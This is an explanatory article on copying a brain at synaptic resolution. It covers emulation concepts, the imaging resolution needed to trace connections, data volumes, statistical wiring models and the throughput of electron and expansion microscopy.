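# Copying the Brain at the Level of Its Synapses: What Imaging Can Show and How Long It Would Take

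## What would it mean to copy a brain at the level of its synapses?

Brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is the attempt to build a computer model that behaves as a brain does, and for the same internal reasons. In most proposals, researchers would start with a dead brain, preserve the tissue, image it finely enough to see each synapse (the junction through which one nerve cell, or neuron, influences another), trace the wiring and run the traced network as software. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, and connectomics is the making and study of such maps. Complete connectomes exist for a small worm and the fruit fly, but not for any mammal.

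Copying a brain is a topic in neuroscience, but it also comes up in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A human brain running as software would be another way to reach AGI. Whether this could happen soon enough to matter depends on how hard the copying is, which depends on what counts as a copy.

### Neurons, synapses and sizes

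A neuron has a cell body, a tree of input branches called dendrites, and an output fibre called the axon, which can also branch many times. There is a voltage across the cell's membrane. Inputs raise or lower this voltage, and when it crosses a threshold, the membrane produces a spike, or action potential, which is a swing in voltage that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon. At a synapse, where the axon meets another cell, the spike triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The chemical crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving cell, which raises that cell's voltage at an excitatory synapse and lowers it at an inhibitory one.

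This leaves out a lot. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and some appear or disappear. Brains learn through these changes, which are called plasticity. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once. Some neurons also pass current directly to each other through pores called gap junctions.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), is the most convenient single source for brain sizes and much else in this field. Its five authors reviewed published work on five organisms, consulted experts and rated existing recordings and models on common scales, but ran no experiments of their own. According to the project page, MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, work began in November 2024, a preprint appeared in October 2025 and the final version followed in January 2026. The authors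 have a stake in the subject. They hope to attract new people to a field in which they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and one of them, Philip Shiu, built a fly-brain model that the survey assesses.

| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm about 1 mm long | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
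| Fruit fly, adult | 130,000–140,000 | about 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,000,000–1,400,000 mm³ |

The work of imaging a brain depends largely on its volume, while the work of running a model of it depends on the number of neurons and synapses. These counts do not grow in proportion to volume. The fly has more neurons than the zebrafish larva in about half the space, and from mouse to human the neuron count rises about 1,300-fold while the volume rises roughly 3,000-fold. Synapses far outnumber neurons. The most precise human estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues report is 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, give or take 17%, or about 10,000 for each of its roughly 16 billion neurons.

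The worm is unusual in the series because only a few of its neurons seem to spike, while the rest appear to signal through graded changes in voltage. Its neurons are also highly specialised compared with those of the other animals. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has worked on emulation since the 1990s, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the worm's neurons (302 by his count) compare better with 302 different regions of a human brain than with 302 human neurons. Success in the worm might therefore transfer poorly to animals with larger brains.

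### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, makes a distinction central to the field between simulation and emulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes, at some chosen level of description.

They also give a stricter version. Suppose a brain's state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, given inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

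Requiring a copy to behave exactly like the original brain is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between a brain and its model could grow until the two diverge, and no model could meet that standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict test. Brains work despite their own noise, so a model whose errors stay below that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original might have behaved.

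Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistics of the text and can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain, since many different brains could have written the same pages. Nobody has run this comparison, but the argument about information does not depend on how good the language model is.

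Usage is looser outside the technical literature. Maximilian Schons, the survey's project lead, writes in his Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, he calls them brain simulators "in a sense". By the definition above, the second statement is correct, at least for the outputs that such models match.

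Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulations from simulations by grading models on seven scales. Connectivity runs from random wiring to a complete connectome with verified synapses, and plasticity runs from none to the full growth and pruning of connections. Neurons may be modeled as the simple units of an artificial neural network, as point neurons, which have no spatial extent and just add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, or as cells with many separate compartments. The remaining scales cover the share of the nervous system in the model, the variety of cell types, neuromodulation and the fineness of time steps. A model that meets set requirements on these scales is a "minimal brain emulation". The requirements don't include accuracy, which they treat as a separate quantity to measure against the real animal.

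In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons proposes four minimum requirements for a copy of a brain: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity that follows from these, and wiring that changes with activity. He concedes that no official list exists, and says that no existing brain model has all four.

The survey calls a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the target brain's neurons. This threshold is useful for guarding against loose claims, but a neuron count is a crude measure of completeness. The human cerebellum takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume but holds about 69 billion neurons. The cerebral cortex holds about 16 billion, and the rest of the brain holds fewer than one billion. A model of only the cerebellum and cortex would therefore meet the threshold, even though it lacked the brainstem and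 the thalamus.

### The work involved

An emulation project has to map the brain's structure, learn how its parts behave, and run the resulting model.

Mapping destroys the brain, but it can be done slowly because preserved tissue keeps. Learning how the brain's parts behave mostly requires living tissue. Researchers record the activity of neurons with electrodes or with fluorescent molecules that light up when a cell is active, and they can switch chosen neurons on or off to see what follows. Zanichelli and colleagues use these recordings both to determine quantities that the wiring alone leaves open, such as how strongly a given synapse acts, and to check the finished model. Running the model requires computers, and usually a simulated body and surroundings too, so that its behaviour can be compared with the animal's.

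Sandberg and Bostrom had divided the work differently, into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating. In their scheme, most of what a modeller needs to know about a particular brain would come from the image. Software would trace the cells, recognise synapses and cell types, and estimate the parameters of each, while the rules would come from general neuroscience. They hypothesise that copying a brain does not require understanding it, which makes the project look more feasible. On this view, the modeller needs a database of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. For instance, if rhythmic activity across many cells matters to thought, a correct model of the cells will produce the rhythm whether or not anyone knows what it is for. They allow that some understanding is necessary, if only to recognise which data are relevant.

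Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, told MIRI in an interview that its report dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data, and that those involved largely agreed it was not really a roadmap. He thinks it left out the hard part, system identification, which means treating a piece of brain as a black box, measuring the signals that go in and come out, and working out the function that turns one into the other. His example was Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus, which models a piece of tissue by its patterns of spikes. Koene also founded a company that makes neural interfaces, so he had reasons to favour recording, but the later survey also treats recording as a core capability in its own right. For mammals, however, Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording from every neuron will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Much of a mouse's or a person's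 neural behaviour would then have to be inferred from structure, using rules that researchers had learned in smaller animals.

### Whose brain, and for what purpose

How much of this work is necessary depends on the aim. Carboncopies, the foundation that Koene started, says that the goal of an emulation determines the resolution and annotations the data must have. People often conflate three goals that need quite different data.

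The most demanding kind of copy is a copy of one particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom call an emulation individual when its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and when it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. If the original was a familiar animal, people who knew it should be able to recognise it. Averages across brains are no use here, because the scan has to capture whatever physical detail stores a memory in that one brain, in nearly every place where it occurs. An error in the scan could lose something the person knew.

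A generic working brain is an easier target. It has to show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species, but it doesn't have to match any particular individual, so researchers can pool data from many animals and fill gaps with typical values. The first worm connectome, from 1986, was generic in this sense because its makers assembled it from electron microscope sections of several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues cite later comparisons, which found that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same sex and age. Worms can evidently function normally despite this variation, but it would make copying a particular worm harder.

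Someone might also want only the brain's algorithms, such as how it learns from few examples or holds a memory for decades. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, describes emulation as a tool for studying the computational solutions found in nature. This goal reverses the 2008 hypothesis, because it treats a running copy as at most a means to understanding. A small, well-measured circuit could be enough if the brain repeats the same design many times. A perfect copy that nobody could explain would satisfy the first two goals but contribute little to this one.

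### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which a model might represent a brain, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. From level 5 on, each level keeps the contents of the previous one and adds finer detail.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
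| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, on a wiring plan common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
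| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | Protein complexes | How proteins have assembled |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A level 1 model, at the top of the table, needs little computing but requires an extraordinary understanding of what each part of the brain computes. Near the bottom, the physics is well understood, but the data and computing required increase down the table, and at level 11 both requirements may be impossible to meet in principle.

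A copy of a brain can work without reproducing its smallest details only if the brain has a property that physicists call scale separation. For example, one can predict the behaviour of a laser beam from a few large-scale quantities, without tracking every atom. No such shortcut exists for a turbulent fluid, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Brain emulation assumes that brains have scale separation at some level between the atom and the whole organ. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that this level might be the synapse, where a simple model of how a synapse affects signals and how its strength changes might stand in for all the chemistry inside it. Copying a brain at the level of its synapses relies on that suggestion being right. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that if brains have no scale separation at any level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

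In an informal poll at the workshop on how much detail would be necessary, the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6, from spiking networks down to metabolism. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala held that level 4 was the least detailed level that could capture an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything the cells compute. The roadmap then based its estimates of scanning and computing on levels 4 to 6.

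The range, which people still cite, records the opinion of a small group who had come to Oxford because the idea interested them. The thirteen participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank by name include neuroscientists as well as the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord. Nobody had built the same brain at both level 4 and level 6 and compared the results with the living animal. When MIRI later asked Koene for his own answer, he said it was "strictly a hunch" that most of the data would come from one level, with deeper measurements in some places. He thought a map of every protein in the brain was less likely to be necessary.

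Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list how much detail a copy needs as an unresolved question, and they call it strictly empirical. They would answer it by studying worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, where researchers can hope to measure wiring, molecules and activity in the same animal and then test which details a model can omit. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also look to functional tests to decide how much fidelity is worth having.

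## How fine must an image be to trace every connection?

Tracing a connection means following an axon to a synapse and then identifying the neuron on the other side. In the mammalian cortex, many excitatory synapses sit on spines, small knobs attached to a dendrite by a narrow neck. The image therefore has to show the neck as well as the axon. If either can't be seen, it is impossible to tell which two neurons the synapse connects.

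Synapses are fairly easy to resolve. Zanichelli and colleagues give their width as 200 to 800 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The fibres leading to them are much thinner. The same researchers put the smallest axons, which lack an insulating sheath, at around 50 nm, and Sandberg and Bostrom give 50 nm or less for both the thinnest axons and the necks of spines. *Automated Detection of Synapses in Serial Section Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Stacks*, a paper on software for finding synapses, gives a less demanding figure of 100 nm for fine axons.

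Electrical noise may limit how thin an axon can be. Spikes depend on ion channels, pores in the membrane that open and close partly at random. According to *Micro-CT and deep learning*, a paper on X-ray imaging of insects, the resulting noise rises exponentially in axons under 100 nm wide and stops them from carrying useful signals. This makes axons of 50 nm seem unlikely, but an axon's width varies along its length, and a spine neck need not carry spikes at all. Since one narrow stretch is enough to break a trace, it is safer to design a scan for 50 nm.

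### From widths to voxels

A voxel is the smallest block of a three-dimensional image, as a pixel is of a flat one. To show a gap between two objects, an image needs at least one voxel entirely inside the gap. Voxels as wide as the gap usually straddle its edges and blend it with the objects on either side. A gap twice as wide as a voxel always contains one whole voxel, wherever the grid falls. This is why the usual sampling rule is that a voxel should be at most half as wide as the smallest feature the image has to distinguish.

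| Structure | Width | Largest voxel under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse, side to side | 200–800 nm | 100–400 nm |
| Thinnest axons and spine necks | about 50 nm | 25 nm |
| Vesicles, the packets that hold neurotransmitter | 40–50 nm | 20–25 nm |
| Synaptic cleft, the gap between the two cells | 10–30 nm | 5–15 nm |
| Gap junction | about 2 nm | 1 nm |

Voxels of 25 nm would be just small enough to follow a 50 nm axon, but real images are noisy, and a fibre only two voxels wide merges easily with its neighbour. At 20 nm, two and a half voxels fit across the axon, and at 10 nm, five do. Showing a 20 nm synaptic cleft also takes 10 nm voxels, though a tracer can often recognise a synapse by its thickened membranes and the vesicles clustered beside it, even when the cleft is unclear. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectomics researchers typically ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nm. Gap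 junctions are too small to resolve at that size.

Some published figures differ because they measure different things. *Estimating neuronal connectivity from axonal and dendritic density fields* calls for a resolution finer than 30 nm, where resolution means the smallest separation an image can show. By the sampling rule, that implies voxels of 15 nm or less. *Challenges of microtome‐based serial block‐face scanning electron microscopy in neuroscience* instead gives a pixel size, under 20 nm. The two figures agree well, but they are not independent confirmation because both papers cite the connectomics researcher Moritz Helmstaedter. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite his work for the 50 nm axon.

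The required resolution also depends on the animal. Fruit fly neurons have finer branches than vertebrate ones, and *An Integrated Micro- and Macroarchitectural Analysis of the Drosophila Brain* puts the requirement for the fly's smallest dendrites at 8 nm per pixel, and ideally 4 nm. *Q&A: Why use synchrotron x-ray tomography for multi-scale connectome mapping?* sets a looser requirement of under 100 nm, but only for detecting neurons and their major connections. It describes the finest imaging as too slow for a whole brain and proposes reserving it for places that strictly need it. Barcodes, molecular tags that identify each neuron, might also relax the requirement.

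### Resolution in depth

Fibres run through the brain in every direction, so an image that is sharp sideways but coarse in depth will lose some of them. Electron microscopists often cut tissue into thin slices and image each one, so each voxel is as deep as the slice is thick. Suppose the slices are 50 nm thick and a 50 nm axon crosses them at 45 degrees. The axon shifts sideways by its full width from one slice to the next, so its new outline doesn't overlap the old one, and a neighbouring axon may have taken its place. With 10 nm slices, the axon shifts by 10 nm and most of the outline still overlaps.

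The participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop settled on voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nm. Very sharp outlines are easier to match from one slice to the next, which partly makes up for the thick slices. Such a voxel has a volume of 1,250 nm³, compared with 1,000 nm³ for a 10 nm cube, so the two produce similar amounts of data. The cube works better for slanted fibres. The *Q&A* also favours equal resolution in all directions because the images are simpler to analyse, although it was written by developers of an X-ray method, who have some stake in the comparison.

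### Why not image a living brain?

A conventional light microscope cannot separate two points closer together than about

d = λ / (2NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 500 nm and a lens with an aperture of 1.0, d is 250 nm. The limit in depth is roughly 2λ/NA², or 1,000 nm for the same lens. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) gives similar practical limits, at best 200 to 300 nm sideways and typically around 1,000 nm in depth. A square 250 nm on a side could hold a bundle of 25 axons, each 50 nm wide, and the microscope would show them as one blur.

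Neuroscientists can still see a thin axon with such a microscope if they label only a few cells, because nothing else nearby is glowing. But a connectome has to include every cell, and when all of them glow, their blurs overlap.

Super-resolution microscopes get around the diffraction limit. *Dense 4D nanoscale reconstruction of living brain tissue* (2023) describes LIONESS, a super-resolution method that has reconstructed living tissue. In one demonstration, the researchers traced a 22-micrometre stretch of dendrite with 38 spines and found 29 axons touching the spines at 39 potential synapses. This is the best counterexample to the claim that fine imaging requires dead tissue. However, the tissue was a slice of hippocampus growing in a dish, so the microscope did not have to see through the rest of a brain.

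In an intact brain, cell membranes and other structures scatter the light, which limits how deep a microscope can image. Zanichelli and colleagues report that ordinary fluorescence microscopy reaches 200 to 300 micrometres. Two-photon microscopes, which excite each fluorescent molecule with two photons of lower energy, reach 600 to 800 micrometres, and three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 mm. The longer wavelengths that allow this extra depth focus less sharply, as the formula shows, and three-photon imaging heats the tissue more than two-photon imaging does. A human brain is about 93 mm high, so nearly all of it is too deep for these microscopes to image.

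Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) covers the whole brain, but its signal weakens as voxels shrink, because it detects hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, and smaller voxels contain fewer of them. The strongest human scanner that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has a field of 11.7 tesla and a resolution slightly better than 0.5 mm. A 20 nm voxel is 25,000 times narrower than a 0.5 mm one, so it holds about 16 trillion times less water and gives a signal weaker by the same factor. Repeating a scan n times improves the signal relative to the noise only by a factor of √n, so making up the difference by repetition alone would take more than 10²⁶ scans.

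Ultrasound can't show every synapse either. Current methods resolve about 100 micrometres. Zanichelli and colleagues consider higher frequencies possible in theory, but these would resolve only 15 to 25 micrometres, about the size of a cell body. To see every synapse in a whole brain, researchers therefore need dead tissue, which they can slice, stain or swell.

### How much data would a whole brain produce?

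A millimetre is a million nanometres, or 100,000 voxels of 10 nm, so a cubic millimetre holds 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, voxels. At two bytes per voxel, that makes 2 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). A mouse brain of about 500 mm³ comes to 10¹⁸ bytes, or 1 exabyte, and a human brain of 1 to 1.4 million mm³ comes to between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). *The Mind of a Mouse*, which makes the case for mapping a whole mouse brain, also gives a figure of roughly a million terabytes, or 1 exabyte.

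Halving the width of a voxel multiplies the data by eight, so small disagreements about resolution have large consequences.

| Voxel width | 1 mm³ | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 16 petabytes | 8 exabytes | 16–22 zettabytes |
| 10 nm | 2 petabytes | 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes |
| 20 nm | 250 terabytes | 125 petabytes | 250–350 exabytes |
| 25 nm | 128 terabytes | 64 petabytes | 128–180 exabytes |

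Real data is in line with this. The largest human sample imaged at synaptic resolution, about 1 mm³ of cortex, produced over 1.4 petabytes.

Without compression, images of a human brain at 10 nm would fill more than a tenth of the world's storage capacity, which one forecast put at 16 zettabytes for 2025. The Allen Institute in Seattle, which works on mouse connectomics, says the data sizes make electron microscopy of an entire human brain impossible, and it has started a project to map axons in larger brains at lower resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a compression method that shrinks images up to 128-fold without harming later tracing, which would reduce the data for a human brain to about 16 to 22 exabytes.

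Moving the data is a similar problem. Imaging a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits per second, or about 5 terabits per second after compression. Google has reported up to 13 petabits per second inside its data centres, so existing networks could carry even the uncompressed stream. Imaging in several colours, which can show different molecules, multiplies the load, and 30 colours would produce 18 petabits per second before compression. If compression works as well on whole brains as its developers report, the Allen Institute's "impossible" is too strong, but storage would still be a major expense.

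The wiring diagram extracted from these images would be far smaller. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes that each synapse takes about 100 bits to describe, including which neurons it connects, its strength, its type and its position on the dendrite. For 170 trillion synapses, that makes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly 2 petabytes. The essay allows another 1,000 bits per neuron, which adds less than 1%.

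The figure of 100 bits per synapse is an assumption, but a reasonable one for the wiring. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. If the file lists synapses under the neuron that sends the signal, each synapse needs a label only for the receiving neuron, which leaves 63 bits for everything else. A copy might need much more information than this, such as the amounts of various proteins at each synapse. Even at 1,000 bits per synapse, the total would be around 20 petabytes, or about a hundred-thousandth of the size of the raw images.

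Researchers don't know where a thin axon leads until they have traced it, so they have to image everything around it. Zanichelli and colleagues would also keep much of the raw data from early scans, since nobody yet knows which details a copy needs.

### Could statistics replace some of the imaging?

One way to avoid collecting this much data is to measure how neurons of each type usually look and connect, and let a computer generate plausible wiring. The simplest version estimates the number of contacts between two cell types by multiplying the density of one type's axons by the density of the other's dendrites at every point and adding up the results. Where both are dense, they should come close often. *Estimating neuronal connectivity from axonal and dendritic density fields* develops this approach with neurons grown by a simulator that Koene helped write. It uses simulated cells because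 the simulator can produce as many as needed, and because slicing damages many sets of real ones. The results therefore don't show whether real neurons follow the rule.

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, did something similar in much more detail. In 2015, Markram and colleagues published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a later version with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The modellers placed neurons of 60 shapes at measured densities, using copies of cells that others had reconstructed. They then connected neurons wherever an axon came close enough to a dendrite, and removed many of these connections until the density of synapses matched experiments.

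This method assumes that closeness largely determines which neurons connect. Narayanan Kasthuri and colleagues tested that assumption in 2015 by reconstructing every cell in a volume of mouse cortex. They followed the excitatory axons and compared the spines each one touched with those on which it formed synapses. Closeness alone did not predict the connections. The volume was tiny, but larger maps also point to selective wiring. The New York Times (2025) reported that the MICrONS project, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, found that some kinds of inhibitory neurons connect only to certain other types of neurons.

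Selective wiring counts against the overlap rule, but it also gives modellers better rules. If a type of inhibitory neuron reliably avoids some cells and targets others, a statistical model can include that pattern. To find such patterns, researchers must finely image and trace at least some tissue, though perhaps not a whole brain.

Better rules would still not be enough to copy a particular person. Suppose an axon passes within reach of ten dendrites and forms synapses with two of them. An accurate statistical model might give each dendrite a 20% chance of being connected, but it can't be used to tell which of the 45 possible pairs this brain has. If the person's memories depend on which dendrites an axon connects to, the copy would lack them.

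A generic working brain is more plausible, since even healthy worms differ widely in their wiring. But development limits how they differ, and a statistical model may produce wiring outside those limits. Blue Brain's model produced spontaneous activity comparable to a living animal's, and its developers recreated five laboratory experiments, though they had calibrated it on two of them. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different combinations of neuron and synapse settings can produce similar activity, so matching activity doesn't show that the wiring is right. Nobody has used this approach to build a whole mammalian brain that behaves like the animal.

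Statistics are most useful for studying the brain's algorithms, where a model can be valuable even if it matches no actual brain. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute built a model of part of the mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. They inferred the connections from experiments, then adjusted them until the model's firing matched recordings. They compared versions with different wiring to predict how this part of the cortex is connected, and independent experiments later confirmed some of the predictions. Another study found that the model didn't reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the cortex, and improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

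## Which imaging methods reach that resolution, and how fast are they?

Researchers can image synapses in dead brain tissue with electron microscopes, with X-rays, or with light microscopes if they swell the tissue first. For all three methods, they usually start by pumping a fixative such as formaldehyde through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised animal. The fixative links the proteins in the animal's cells together, which holds the cells' structure in place. The researchers then remove the brain, and the later steps depend on the microscope.

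Developers often give a microscope's speed in voxels per second, but voxel size differs between methods. The volume of original tissue that one instrument can image in a year is a better basis for comparison.

### Electron microscopy

Electrons scatter strongly from heavy atoms but only weakly from the light atoms that make up most of a cell. Microscopists therefore soak the tissue in heavy metals, which bind mainly to membranes and dense clusters of protein. In *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025) used an established recipe from electron microscopy. They stained the tissue with osmium twice and then with uranium and lead, replaced its water with alcohol and then with liquid epoxy resin, and heated the resin at 70 °C for about three days until it hardened.

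Electrons penetrate at most a few hundred nanometres of tissue, so imaging a volume requires thousands of thin layers. In transmission electron microscopy, a diamond knife cuts sections about 30 to 40 nm thick, and the beam passes through each one to a camera. In scanning electron microscopy, a focused beam sweeps across a surface and a detector collects the electrons that come back. The surface may be a section on a strip of tape or the top of the block itself. If it is the block, a knife or an ion beam removes the top layer after each image to expose the next.

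An ion beam can remove layers of 5 to 20 nm, which gives voxels that are equally fine in every direction. But the beam loses energy as it crosses the block, and over hundreds of micrometres the surface becomes uneven, so larger samples have to be cut into slabs. Both ways of shaving the block destroy each layer, so a bad image can't be retaken. Sections on tape can be imaged again, but they can fold, warp, stain unevenly or get lost. A cubic millimetre cut at 40 nm makes 25,000 sections. If one is missing, a 50 nm axon that crosses the sections at 45 degrees reappears 80 nm from where it was last visible, more than its own width.

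The images also contain little chemical information. They show a synapse's membranes and vesicles, but not which receptor proteins it has. To identify those proteins, researchers have to label them in the same tissue, image it with a light microscope, and align the two sets of images.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) collects speeds for the fastest systems. Yin and colleagues (2020) automated six second-hand transmission microscopes, which together imaged 1 mm³ of tissue in six months with voxels of 4 × 4 × 40 nm, a rate of a third of a cubic millimetre per microscope per year. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged the cubic millimetre of human cortex mentioned earlier in 326 days using a scanning microscope with 61 beams, a rate of about 1.1 mm³ per year.

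A multi-beam microscope splits its electron beam so that each part scans its own patch of the surface, and software stitches the patches together. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest model has 91 beams and can reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts. After allowing for downtime and sample changes, they estimate an effective rate of 100 to 200 million, less than 6% of the burst speed. Even that estimate may be too high. The human sample had voxels of 4 × 4 × 33 nm, so the 61-beam microscope averaged only about 67 million per second over the 326 days. With 10 nm cubes, 100 to 200 million voxels per second would amount to a projected 3 to 6 mm³ per year.

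Comparing speed per instrument also favours expensive microscopes. The 61-beam microscope cost about $4 million, while each of the six modified transmission microscopes cost about $250,000. For the same money, the slower transmission microscopes would image nearly five times as much tissue.

Transmission microscopes are also getting faster. They spend much of their time moving the sample between pictures. Zheng and colleagues built microscopes that deflect the beam across nine neighbouring tiles before the sample has to move, which eliminates eight of every nine movements. They estimate that four of these microscopes, running 65% of the time, would image 1 mm³ in 37 days, or 2.5 mm³ per microscope per year. Collins and colleagues list a rate equivalent to 3.6 mm³ per year, but that is close to what the microscopes would achieve with no downtime, so the lower figure is safer.

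Cutting is less of a bottleneck. One automated tape system has collected over 4,000 sections a day, each about 1 mm² in area and 40 nm thick. At that pace it could supply more than 50 mm³ of tissue a year, enough for many microscopes, if the sections survive.

### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy gets around the diffraction limit of light microscopes by moving structures further apart. Researchers attach the proteins in fixed tissue to a gel of the absorbent kind used in nappies, break down whatever still holds the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and carries the proteins with it, ideally by the same factor in every direction. The resolution in terms of the original tissue is then

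effective resolution = optical resolution / expansion factor

*Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues*, a review, gives the example of a microscope that resolves about 300 nm. A gel that swells the tissue four- to fivefold improves this to about 70 nm, which is still too coarse to separate the thinnest axons. At 16-fold expansion, the same microscope would resolve about 19 nm.

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, by Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues, describes a method that reaches this range, called LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics). The team cut mouse brains into slices 50 micrometres thick, treated them with compounds that anchor proteins to a gel, and formed the first gel inside the tissue. Heat and detergent loosened the tissue, and water swelled it about fourfold. At this stage they could add antibodies that bind to chosen proteins.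 They next added a second gel, which doesn't swell, to keep the first from shrinking back while they added a third. The third gel brought the total expansion to about 16-fold. Finally, they added a fluorescent dye that binds to nearly every kind of protein, so that all the cells showed up together.

The microscope resolved about 280 nm sideways and 730 nm in depth. Dividing by the expansion factor of 16 gives an effective resolution of roughly 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth. This resolution varied between samples because the expansion factor did, with a mean of 15.4 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

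To test whether people could trace axons in these images, Tavakoli and colleagues used mice in which a few neurons make a green fluorescent protein, which showed the true path of each of these neurons. Two tracers who could see only the general protein stain followed 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in total, and agreed on a wrong path in one of them. That is about 1.1 errors per millimetre, though a rate based on a single error is very uncertain. In a similar test on dendrites, the tracers correctly identified 259 of 289 spines. The 10% loss matters because each missed spine usually means a missed excitatory connection.

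Software did fairly well on LICONN images. Before any human correction, it kept 92.8% of the hand-traced path length correctly connected, which Tavakoli and colleagues consider comparable to the best results from electron microscopy. Automatic detection of complete excitatory synapses scored about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed synapses and false ones. The density of spines and the balance of excitatory and inhibitory synapses also matched earlier electron microscopy data. But those data came from other samples, and comparing both methods on the same piece of tissue would give stronger evidence that LICONN misses no more than electron microscopy does.

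The largest volume in the study was 396 × 109 × 22 micrometres, just under a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. An ordinary spinning-disc confocal microscope, which scans about 300 points of light at once, imaged it in 6.5 hours. If it ran around the clock, it would cover 1.3 mm³ per year, slightly more than the 61-beam electron microscope managed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe LICONN's throughput as well below that of multi-beam electron microscopy. This is true in voxels per second, where LICONN reaches 17 million, but each of its voxels covers more than four times the volume, which makes up the difference. The comparison is biased towards LICONN, because a 6.5-hour run includes few of the interruptions that slow a project lasting most of a year.

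Its main advantage is that it can label specific proteins in the same images that show the wiring. Antibodies against the protein SHANK2 marked excitatory synapses, and antibodies against gephyrin marked inhibitory ones. The developers also labelled connexin-43, a protein found in the gap junctions of astrocytes, which are not neurons. Gap junctions are usually missing from connectomes, but mapping the electrical connections between neurons would require antibodies against other proteins, and the heat treatment damages some of the sites where antibodies bind.

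Larger samples are a problem because 16-fold expansion in every direction increases the volume about 4,000-fold. The lens could focus through 0.6 mm of gel, or about 40 micrometres of original tissue. To go deeper, Tavakoli and colleagues imaged a layer, sliced off most but not all of it so that no unimaged tissue was lost, and then imaged the next. Twelve rounds took them through 205 micrometres. They also expanded slices 300 micrometres thick, which looked as good as the thinner ones, but they tested tracing less thoroughly in these.

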